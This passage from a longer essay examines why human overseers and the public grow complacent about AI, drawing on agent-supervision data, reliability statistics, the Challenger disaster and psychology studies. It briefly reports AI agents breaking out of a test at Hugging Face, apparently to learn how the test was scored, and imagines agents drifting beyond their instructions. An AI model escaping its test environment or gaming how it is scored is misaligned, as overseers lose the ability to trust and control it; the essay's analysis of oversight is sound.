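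Anthropic reads this as a change of method. Beginners check each action in advance, while veterans let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The numbers also fit the more skeptical description in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which notes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

But interruptions would rise even if people were no more watchful than before. A beginner who spots a bad action can refuse it when the agent asks for permission, while a veteran who has turned approvals off can only interrupt. Comparing how closely the two supervise would require adding refusals to interruptions, and the published figures do not include refusals.

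Many interruptions also have little to do with catching dangerous actions. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the second was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In another 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop may be reasonable, because a better agent needs less correction, but supervisors would also intervene less if they had become complacent.

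These figures don't include the share of failures that people missed, which is the measurement that made the flight simulation useful. A company could measure this by occasionally inserting a harmless wrong action, such as an edit to the wrong copy of a file, and counting how often users noticed. Without such a test, the data show that experienced users review fewer actions in advance, but not whether they miss more mistakes.

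The comparison may also make experience look better or worse than it is, because people who distrusted the agent may have quit long before their 750th session. Anthropic sells the product, so it has a reason to prefer the reassuring reading, though it also published the less flattering internal figure. Most of the users were writing software, where people can often undo a mistake, which Brown could not do.

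### What 3,000 uses without a failure can prove

Joan's 3,000 clean payments are real evidence that her agent is reliable, and a standard formula gives their weight. Suppose the agent gets each payment wrong with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* correct payments in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

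(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent makes 3,000 payments without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If its true error rate were higher, a run of 3,000 correct payments would happen less than 5% of the time.

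Joan can use this to decide whether checking is worth her time. Suppose the agent makes 50 payments a day and a wrong one costs $400 to fix. At the upper bound, she should expect one wrong payment every 20 working days, which costs an average of $20 a day. Checking takes half an hour a day, which is worth $25 at her hourly rate of $50, so on these figures she was right to turn the approvals off.

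While Joan approved each payment, she would probably have noticed a mistake. Now that she has stopped, she wouldn't, so another 3,000 payments without a complaint are weaker evidence that the machine works than the first 3,000 were. They may contain errors that nobody has found yet.

In August the company that makes the agent replaces the AI model inside it, but nothing on Joan's screen looks different. The first 3,000 payments came from the old model, so if she can't assume that the two behave alike, she has to start counting again. After 40 payments by the new model, the bound is 3/40, or 7.5%. (The exact figure is 7.2%, because the approximation is a little rough for so few payments.) At 50 payments a day, that allows for almost four wrong ones daily, so checking is clearly worth half an hour again.

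The new version can also change suppliers' bank details, which the old one could not. A long clean record is evidence only about what the machine could do at the time. Joan has never seen the agent change bank details, so she can't use her record to estimate how often it will get them wrong, since 3/0 is undefined. The same update may have made the agent better at paying invoices and given it a way to send every payment to a stranger.

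New conditions cause the same problem even when the machine stays the same. By White's account, Brown had driven his Tesla over 39,000 miles in about ten months, with Autopilot for roughly six of those months. Very few of those miles can have involved a trailer crossing the road directly in front of him, so thousands of miles of good lane-keeping were little evidence of how the car would respond to one. According to the NTSB, when federal regulators tested a Tesla and a comparable Mercedes after the crash, neither responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path.

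The formula also doesn't account for how bad a failure would be. One wrong payment in 1,000 is a nuisance if it pays the fishmonger twice, but a disaster if it empties an account. Someone who wants an upper limit on the chance of a rare disaster needs either an enormous number of trials or a good understanding of how the machine works.

### A lucky escape can look like a success

In April 2016, a month before he died, Brown posted a video titled "Autopilot Saves Model S". Judging by the title, he counted the close call in the machine's favour. That may have been fair, but people also tend to be reassured by near misses in which mostly luck prevented an accident.

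In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a spacecraft project that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. The manager made the same decisions in each version. People rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the failed one.

In another of their experiments, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover despite the risk of a damaging dust storm. Some learned that the rover had come through such conditions unharmed before. Everyone received the same odds of damage, but those who knew this were much more likely to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a near miss can make a danger feel smaller even when people can state the odds correctly.

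Some reassurance is justified, since surviving is evidence of safety. The mistake is to record a near miss only as a survival. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a rocket's seals are sturdy or fragile, and expects the following results from a single flight:

| Result of one flight | If the seals are sturdy | If the seals are fragile |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 90% | 20% |
| Damage, but the rocket survives | 9% | 60% |
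| Loss of the rocket | 1% | 20% |

The rocket comes back with damaged seals. Before the flight, the engineer put the chance that the seals are fragile at 50%. A rocket has a 99% chance of coming back if its seals are sound and an 80% chance if they are fragile, so if she records only that it came back, her estimate falls to 0.80 / (0.99 + 0.80), or about 45%. The chance of coming back with damage is 9% if the seals are sound and 60% if they are fragile, so if she records the damage as well, her estimate rises to 0.60 / (0.09 + 0.60), or about 87%. Leaving out the damage makes her slightly less worried after a flight that should have alarmed her.

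How people describe an event affects which of these calculations they make. In later work with Matthew Cronin (2012), Tinsley and Dillon found that people became more complacent after a near miss that looked like a disaster avoided, and more careful after one that looked like a disaster that almost happened. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which people contained, could be described either way.

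### NASA studied the damage and accepted it

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber rings were supposed to form a seal. Engineers had known for years that the rings sometimes came back damaged.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how engineers came to accept damage to the O-rings that sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had assumed hot gas would not damage the rings at all. When a ring came back eroded from the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers investigated, calculated that it could have withstood more erosion, and noted that there was a second ring behind it. They classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Similar damage on later flights then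 seemed normal, and when worse damage appeared, they analysed it and widened the range they accepted.

Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She argued that people mostly followed the rules and that each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it. She rejected the popular story that managers broke the rules and knowingly gambled with astronauts' lives. Unlike Brown and Joan, the engineers who accepted the damage kept looking. They were experts who inspected the rings after every flight, but they changed their minds about what counted as a problem.

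The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching because cold might stiffen the rings. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the participants had not properly compared flights with ring damage to flights without it. All four earlier launches with joints colder than 65°F had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. That morning was about 15 degrees colder than at any previous launch.

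Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The 3/*n* bound for the previous 24 flights is 3/24, or 12.5%, so even if conditions had never changed, the record could not have ruled out a loss rate of one flight in ten. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that some managers put the risk at about one in 100,000. It would take about 300,000 flights without a loss to support that figure.

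A similar drift could happen at an AI company. An agent goes slightly beyond its instructions, and the staff investigate, find no harm and list the behaviour as known. When the next agent goes a little further, they compare it with the list instead of the original rule. Vaughan's case shows that competent people can behave this way, but not how often they do. Historians study Challenger because it exploded, and they rarely study organisations that accepted a strange reading and turned out to be right.

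### Does any of this apply to the public?

Some writers use "complacency" to describe whole populations. Imagining the Digital Future's *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience* collects 15 expert essays about life with AI. In one, the author Maggie Jackson writes that "the biggest danger in the coming years will be human complacency". She attributes it to a natural desire for ease and to companies that design products to be effortless. These claims are opinions rather than measurements, and they apply the word to much more than a person missing a reading on a gauge.

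Competing demands probably draw citizens' attention away from AI, as they did for the people in the flight simulation, who watched the gauges well when they had nothing else to do but badly when they also had to steer and pump fuel. Citizens have rent to pay and relatives to look after. This fits the polls in which voters express concern about AI but rank it below the cost of living, and it suggests that repeating the warning may not change that ranking. Knowing that the software was fallible did not keep the steady group watching either.

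People may also trust one AI system because another has a clean record. Someone who has asked a chatbot 3,000 questions without harm has good evidence that asking it questions is fairly safe. This isn't evidence about AI in general, including agents that control bank accounts or power stations, for the same reason that Joan's payments weren't evidence about changing bank details, but she may feel that it is. The mathematics and studies of operators suggest that people generalise in this way, but it would take a separate experiment to show that they do.

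Other parts of the theory don't apply well to the public. An operator has a particular gauge to watch, knows what a fault looks like and can press a key to fix it. She also sees failures fairly often, at least two every ten minutes in the simulation. A citizen who worries about losing control of AI has no similar way to spot or fix a fault, and she has never seen the worst kind of failure because it has never happened. There is also no agreed standard for how much she should check the world's AI systems.

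The timing doesn't fit this explanation either, because Americans' overall worry about AI has not faded as the technology has become familiar. Rosalie Day, another contributor to the essays, expects most people to respond to AI with "a despondent shrug". That seems more like giving up on a problem they have noticed than no longer looking for one.

The public might stay alert, as the variable group did. Its members caught most failures because the software kept changing, and AI systems make many visible mistakes. Jackson also sees signs of resistance, such as universities returning to oral and handwritten exams. But people may learn to watch only for the mistakes they have seen. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent court cases will check every citation but may never think to check what else an agent did while it had access to his files.

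The laboratory results apply most directly to people whose job resembles the experiment, such as staff who watch agents during tests, evaluators who read the agents' logs, and users like Joan. The public depends on these people much as airline passengers depend on pilots. A passenger who reads a magazine isn't complacent, because watching the gauges isn't her job, but she is still in danger if the pilot stops watching them.

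Designers can plant copies of a fault that has happened before, count how many the operators miss, and redesign the machine to keep the operators alert. They can't do this for a kind of failure that has never happened until someone has imagined it.

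## Why is it hard to picture a machine acting against people?

Nobody has lived through a machine takeover, so people have to imagine one to judge how likely it is. Günther Anders thought the human imagination was too limited to grasp catastrophes on that scale. Psychologists have since proposed narrower causes that are easier to test. They have mostly tested them on other subjects, including lists of names, pollution figures and attacks on satellites, so their results may not carry over to AI.

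### People judge danger by the examples they remember

The availability heuristic is a shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 by reading people lists of 39 names. One list had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men. Famous names are easier to remember, and 80 of 99 people wrongly said that the sex with the more famous names had more names on the list.

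The shortcut works well for everyday events, because common things are usually easier to recall, but badly for a danger that has never happened. A woman who has had three scam texts this week, and has never heard of an AI system that nobody could switch off, will think of fraud first. She is right to for now, but she would still think of fraud first if a takeover were two years away.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, apply this idea to AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wanted to know why three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced a mass movement. They report that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout the open letters and summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided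 in a chatbot. This one vivid death seems to have prompted more searches than any of the statements about human extinction.

That fits the availability heuristic, but parents may have searched because the story was about a child. The Hugging Face break-in was a stricter test because it gave people a real example of machines acting on their own. General opinion of AI hardly changed afterward. Either a lack of examples was not the main obstacle, or this example was too technical for most people to remember.

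### Films make the idea familiar and easy to dismiss

Most people can think of machines turning on humans, because they have seen *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Ex Machina*. These films would make a takeover seem likely if people judged only by how easily an example came to mind, but people also remember that the example came from a film, which is poor evidence about the world. Someone who thinks of Arnold Schwarzenegger when a scientist warns about loss of control may understand the warning but find it hard to take seriously.

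Trippenbach and colleagues think films give audiences reference points for a danger with no precedent, but also leave them with the impression that AI takeover is fiction, like superhero villains. They cite other writers on popular culture for this and do not measure either effect themselves, so their paper doesn't show which is larger.

People also learn from films what a dangerous machine looks like. A thriller needs a villain, so its machines usually hate people or plot against them, and they often have bodies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no body, and METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how a test was scored. Someone who expects a film villain might read about the break-in and see only a computer fault.

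Fiction can still move people. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as one of the films that raised public attention to an issue. They argue that it worked because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of their own cities. Viewers of *The Terminator* had no comparable pictures or memories of machines destroying a real city. The explanation is reasonable, but it was based on a single film and made after the fact, and the nuclear arms race was in the news that year anyway.

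### A machine without feelings seems harmless

People readily see intentions. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and asked them to describe it. All but one described the shapes as living beings acting on purpose.

People who see a triangle as angry know on reflection that it can't be. That correction is sensible, but it can mislead them about AI. They may reason that a computer can't turn on anyone because it has no wishes, even though a robot fetching coffee could run over a cat without wishing it any harm.

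Arthur Samuel reasoned much like this in 1960, and the cognitive scientists Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach came close to it in *The Perils of Letting Machines into the Hive Mind* (Nautilus, 2017). They argued that a machine can't share a person's intentions, so it is a tool, more like a microwave oven than a colleague. A navigation device would take the pretty route by the lake only if somebody had programmed it to. They expected accidents, because a machine will do the wrong thing in a situation its designer never thought of, but they did not describe a machine that takes the initiative without sharing anyone's intentions.

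It isn't clear how many people think that only a machine with feelings could be dangerous. The polls described earlier asked people what they feared, not why they thought a machine could or couldn't do it. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* offers an indirect clue. In October 2025, he and his colleagues at Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The concern that AI might suffer came last by a wide margin. All the others averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), including superintelligence and handing more and more control to AI.

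People who dismiss the idea of AI suffering were not, on average, calm about superintelligence. This is weak evidence against the idea that people think a machine needs feelings to be dangerous. Some of them may have thought AI could suffer but not cared, and others may have feared superintelligence because it threatened their jobs.

The assumption that a machine needs feelings to act against people could matter more among those who know something about computers. In the study by Tully and colleagues, the people who knew least about AI were more afraid of it. Someone who learns that a chatbot has no feelings might lose that fear for a bad reason, since a machine could act against people without having feelings.

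### People think they understand the devices they use

In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood ordinary devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, and then to write out, step by step, how the devices work. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

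Sloman and Fernbach think people overestimate what they know because they mistake knowledge they can get from others for their own. In one experiment they describe in Nautilus, people looked up simple facts about finance, such as what a share is, and then played an investment game where those facts didn't help. They bet far more on their own performance than people who had not searched, but did no better.

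An AI agent seems likely to produce this illusion. Joan, the bookkeeper, knows how to tell her agent to pay the fishmonger, and it does. She might easily mistake this for knowing what the agent will do in general, because nothing in her work requires her to explain how it chooses an action. But this conclusion is extrapolated from experiments on zips and web searches. Frequent AI users' lower test scores don't prove that they have the illusion, because people can know little about something and be well aware that they know little.

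A person who can't explain how her toilet works can count on a plumber to do so. Engineers can't explain a trained AI system equally well, because developers can't fully predict what their own systems will do. People who admit that they don't understand AI can therefore still be overconfident about how well its developers understand it.

### Distant dangers feel abstract

Psychologists call an event psychologically distant if it seems far away in time or space, unlikely, or likely to happen only to other people. People tend to think about distant events abstractly and about close ones in concrete detail. Trippenbach and colleagues make the related argument that people engage poorly with information they can't connect to their own lives. Nobody has a personal memory of losing control of an AI system, so people can't connect warnings about it to their own experience.

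Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the best recent experiments on distance in *The As-If Machine*. They built a tool that asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write a story about their own lives in a possible future. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,007 Americans to three groups. One group spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. Another read an existing story on a related subject, and the third used the tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

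Afterwards, people rated how close the issue felt to their own lives and how much they supported doing something about it. The effects below are in standard deviations, the same scale as *d* in the studies of dependence.

| Effect of writing the personal story | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Feels closer than after reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Feels closer than after unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
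| More support than after reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| More support than after unrelated writing | 0.10 (may be chance) | 0.67 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.38 means the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the issue than about 65% of those who read one. The tool mainly raised the lowest scores, so fewer people felt the issue had almost nothing to do with them.

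The satellite experiment resembles the old claim about dependence. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that a commuter may not realise how much her journey relies on satellites until they fail. People who spent six minutes imagining that failure became more willing to pay to prevent it. Science funding came to feel closer by the same amount, but support for it barely changed, so feeling closer to an issue is not always enough to increase support.

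Neither experiment was about AI. They show that reducing distance can increase concern, but this doesn't prove that distance was why people were unconcerned before, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. Many people have had a long wait for a doctor, so they can imagine one more easily than an AI system that resists correction. Experiments in which researchers warned people about AI directly are a better guide to what changes minds about it.

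### Poles rated AI as slightly more dangerous for other people

In the Clearer Thinking survey, 55% of people were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. Travis M. compared each person's two answers and found that 43% were more concerned for society and 2.4% for themselves.

One possible reason is unrealistic optimism, the tendency to rate one's own risk as lower than that of comparable people. Neil Weinstein described it in 1980 after asking 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 life events with those of their classmates. On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones.

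A group can underestimate its members' risk from AI even if no one can say which of them are wrong. Suppose AI will harm 30 of the 100 people in a village. If everyone puts their own risk at 20%, they can't all be right, because their risks must average 30%. The plumber may be right about her own risk, but then someone else, perhaps the translator, must be in more danger than he thinks.

The most direct test for AI comes from Poland, where SWPS University's *To nie mnie zastapi AI* ("It's not me AI will replace") reports an online survey of 1,029 adults in September and October 2025. Respondents estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely AI was to harm the working or private lives of four groups of people in the coming months or years. The table compares their estimates for other people with those for themselves or the people closest to them.

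| Whose risk | Points higher than for self or close ones | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Average person in their city | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| Average citizen of Poland | 2.4 | 0.23 |
| Average person in the world | 3.7 | 0.35 |

The pattern is consistent and did not vary clearly with age, education, sex or employment, but it is very small. Women put the risks almost five points higher than men did, which is a bigger difference than the one between people's answers about their own family and about the average person on Earth. A Pole might also be right to think that the average person in the world is more vulnerable to AI than she is.

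However, the question's wording may obscure some of the optimism, because it covered harm to "you *or* those closest to you", which includes several people. If AI had a 20% chance of harming each of five people, independently, the chance that it harms at least one of them would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Anyone who took the wording literally should therefore have given a much higher number for their own circle than for a single average person. Most respondents probably didn't do this calculation and just thought about how safe they felt, in which case the small gap is a roughly accurate measure of their optimism.

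In Pew data, about three in four American workers expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, but only about a third expected one on their own work. The Phoenix Center, an American policy research group, warns against calling such gaps a bias too quickly. To show that these workers are too optimistic, someone would have to know their true personal risk, and nobody does yet.

SWPS University suggests that people who see AI as a problem for others will find it easier to put off preparing for it. This is plausible, but the survey included no question about whether respondents were preparing.

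Unrealistic optimism also applies to some dangers from machines much better than to others. Joan might think that other bookkeepers' agents will send money to the wrong people but hers won't. She can't think that she is less at risk than other people from an AI that wipes out humanity, because it would kill everyone. She could still believe that extinction is very unlikely, but then she would consider everyone's risk low, not just her own.

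### Two years of doubling

A quantity grows exponentially if it keeps multiplying by the same number over equal periods, as when it doubles every four months. Most people badly underestimate such growth. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue series of numbers that grew this way, such as an index of pollution. Often two-thirds of them gave an answer less than a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth to them first did not help.

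Suppose an AI agent can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of the tasks it can manage doubles every four months. An office manager sees it go from one hour to two and assumes it will gain another hour every four months.

| Months from now | Doubling every 4 months | Straight-line guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
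| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| 20 | 32 hours | 6 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 7 hours |

After eight months her guess is off by only an hour, which she might put down to a good week. After two years the amount of work the agent can do has doubled six times, to 2⁶ = 64 hours. That is more than a week and a half of a full-time job, and she expected less than a day's worth. Half of the increase came in the last four months.

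Her mistake about timing is even larger. Suppose she plans to write rules for the agent once it can do 40 hours of work by itself. Using her straight line, she expects that to take 39 steps of four months, or 13 years. It actually takes about 5.3 doublings, or 21 months.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a doubling time of seven months for AI capabilities, which would give the agent about 11 hours after two years instead of 64. It suggests that AI may be another case of people expecting linear change and getting exponential change. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise argue that the public didn't respond to *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, because people misjudge growth. Neither source tests its explanation.

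There is better evidence that specialists have underestimated AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI systems' scores on two difficult tests. They expected the best score on one of them, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13% by mid-2022, but it was about 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress again in the follow-up contest for 2023, and that AI experts did even worse than the forecasters.

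That may not have been because they misjudged exponential growth. A test score can't keep doubling, because it can't go above 100%, and people can be too cautious for many other reasons. Experts have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Misjudging growth is also a poor explanation for why people don't picture a machine acting *against* them. It can make them expect powerful machines too late, but it doesn't affect what they think those machines will do. The office manager could learn to extrapolate perfectly and still expect 64 hours of obedient work.

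### Do people avoid the subject because it reminds them of death?

The first obstacle Trippenbach and colleagues list is that people avoid thinking about death. Their argument relies on terror management theory, which holds that awareness of death causes anxiety and that people protect themselves by clinging to their culture and self-esteem. On this view, a warning that AI will kill everyone makes listeners defensive, so they dismiss it.

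In a typical experiment on the theory, half the participants write about their own death and half about something neutral, such as watching television. After a few minutes of distraction, everyone reads an essay that criticises their country. According to the theory, those who wrote about death will judge the essay's author more harshly, because their country helps give their lives a meaning that will outlast them.

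This effect once looked very solid. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) recounts an analysis of 277 experiments that found an average correlation of 0.35. But the paper's own five studies failed to find the effect, and their pooled average was not clearly different from zero. One of the studies was meant to test whether thinking about the end of humanity, which is close to what a warning about AI asks people to do, works like thinking about one's own death. Since even reminders of one's own death had no clear effect, there was little to compare it with.

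In a larger test, *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019), 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants repeated a classic experiment from 1994. Some laboratories had help from the original researchers and some did not, but neither group reproduced the finding. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failures, one with 101 people in Norway and one with 784 in the United States.

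The older literature may also have looked stronger than it was because journals prefer positive results. In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) analysed 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their mind. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but correcting for missing negative results gave estimates from 0.15 down to −0.36, depending on the method.

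*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), which covers at least 643 studies, concludes that some of the effects are probably real, though many individual ones may be spurious. It advises researchers to plan for a correlation of 0.18. Squared, that would account for about 3% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 12% for the older figure of 0.35.

*Registered replication report study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012* (Rife, 2025) supports one part of the theory. Across 22 laboratories and 3,447 people, reminders of death brought death-related thoughts to mind. But the effect was stronger when researchers measured it immediately, whereas the theory predicts that people push such thoughts away at first and that the thoughts return after a delay. Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation depends most on people pushing the thoughts away immediately, since a person who dismisses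 a frightening headline does so within seconds.

Their own results don't fit well with death avoidance either. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, came last overall. They were worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

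Distance or disbelief explains the low score better than fear does. If people were avoiding the thought of death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed too, but they did moderately well. In focus groups, people discussing children repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves. Americans seem willing to think about death when they can see how it would happen and who would die.

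The test also forced people to call one message the least compelling, even if they would happily sign a petition on any of the six themes, so a message that came last could still persuade some people. The researchers measured what people said would persuade them, not what they did afterwards.

### People usually fear this kind of risk more, not less

All of these causes are supposed to make people too calm about AI, but an older and better established line of research predicts the opposite. Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new and how controllable they were. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that the ratings mostly reduce to two dimensions.

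- Dread risk is high if a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly.
- Unknown risk is high if a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects or poorly understood by science.

Dread matters most in how people judge risk. The higher a hazard scored for dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. When two groups of ordinary Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, both put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th.

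An autonomous machine that escapes human control would be new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic, so it should score near the top on both dimensions. *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015) adds that the public and the media are very likely to discuss risks that score high on both, and that people often underestimate risks that score low on both. This account predicts that the public would be alarmed about AI, and most Americans told pollsters that they were.

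Researchers have begun to apply Slovic's approach to AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) uses it to compare the views of the general public with those of academic AI experts. PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* reports that ordinary people were deeply concerned about a total loss of human control, while experts thought such outcomes highly unlikely. Experts and the public once disagreed in a similar way about nuclear power. The public's concern is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people can't picture the danger, unless experts find it even harder to picture.

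Slovic's work is still consistent with people feeling calm about particular machines. People tend to think that a technology they find useful is also safe, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* describes this pattern as consistent across many fields. They also fear a hazard less if it is familiar and they feel in control of it. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) similarly suggests that people's views of AI depend partly on how close they are to the technology and on whether they have a specific use or AI in general in mind, and that the positive views are usually about specific uses.

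Joan could therefore hold two opinions without noticing any conflict. When a pollster asks about AI and human survival, she thinks of something vast that nobody can stop, and says she is very concerned. When she opens her laptop, she sees a useful program that she chose herself and has used for months, and the worst thing she can imagine it doing is paying the fishmonger twice. Her fear of a vast, unstoppable AI gives her no reason to turn payment approvals back on for the program she uses.

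## What do people learn from experts, companies and the press?

Joan, the bookkeeper, can't work out how likely AI systems are to escape human control. She has no way to test one and would understand little of the research. So she does what most people do about medicines and bridges, and relies on what others say and how worried they look. This is sensible if the others know more than she does and have no reason to mislead her, but not if they are all just relying on one another.

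### Three students sat in the smoke

For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley pumped white smoke through a wall vent into a room where male Columbia University students were filling in a questionnaire. They gave the students six minutes to report it.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 (75%) |
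| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Three students, no actors | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

A group of three students should have been more likely to report the smoke than one student alone. If each had a 75% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, all three would stay silent less than 2% of the time (0.25³). About 98% of groups should therefore have reported it, but only 38% did. There were only eight groups, but the gap is very large.

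The students who stayed in their seats said they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a truth gas. Latané and Darley thought each student had looked at the others to judge whether the smoke mattered, and had seen people who appeared calm because they too were trying not to look frightened. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone has private doubts but takes the others' calm as evidence that the doubts are silly.

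The bystander effect has limits. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the presence of others did not deter people from intervening in violent or dangerous emergencies, and sometimes made them more likely to step in. In security camera footage from the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten public fights and assaults. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* describes the effect only as weaker when people see the situation as dangerous.

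The presence of others seems to keep people from acting mainly when they aren't sure what they are seeing, and less when the danger is obvious, as when someone throws a punch. People reading about AI are usually unsure. When a story says that agents broke out of a test, most readers can't tell whether it describes the start of something terrible or a badly configured computer.

A pollster could test whether pluralistic ignorance keeps people quiet about AI by asking them how worried they are and how worried they think everyone else is. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues made a similar comparison for climate policy in 2022. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported the main policies, but the average American guessed that only 37% to 43% did. If people underestimate their neighbours' worry about AI by as much, the smoke-filled room would describe their situation well. But newspapers have repeatedly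 reported polls showing that most people are worried, which could correct that misperception.

### Yudkowsky predicted that no alarm would ring

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment to argue that people would never get a clear signal to act on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

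Yudkowsky's argument starts with fire alarms. Most of them are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Yet people who would sit through the smoke will leave when the alarm rings. He argued that the alarm lets everyone know, at the same moment, that nobody will look foolish for leaving. People often think they are unsure about the danger when they are nervous about what others will think.

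He then argued that AI would produce many warning signs, but none that would make it respectable to worry. Each time a machine does something impressive, people can reasonably conclude that the task was easier than it looked, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Experts can't reliably predict the timing, because a breakthrough can seem distant even to the people about to make it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they achieved it two years later. So people who wait for worry to become respectable will still be waiting when AGI arrives.

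Katja Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI, accepted that embarrassment makes people too calm but disputed the rest. Real fire alarms, she pointed out, don't reliably get people out of buildings. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang as well, and the person surrounded by unconcerned actors still stayed put. She also mentions a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979 that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, some of whom had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. (Much of her other evidence is a month's worth of tweets from people ignoring alarms, which is entertaining but proves only that it happens.)

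Grace thought that societies usually come to take a danger seriously without any alarm. Evidence accumulates, a few people risk looking silly, and each of them makes it less embarrassing for the next. She thought social pressure slows the growth of concern, whereas Yudkowsky thought it more or less prevents that growth.

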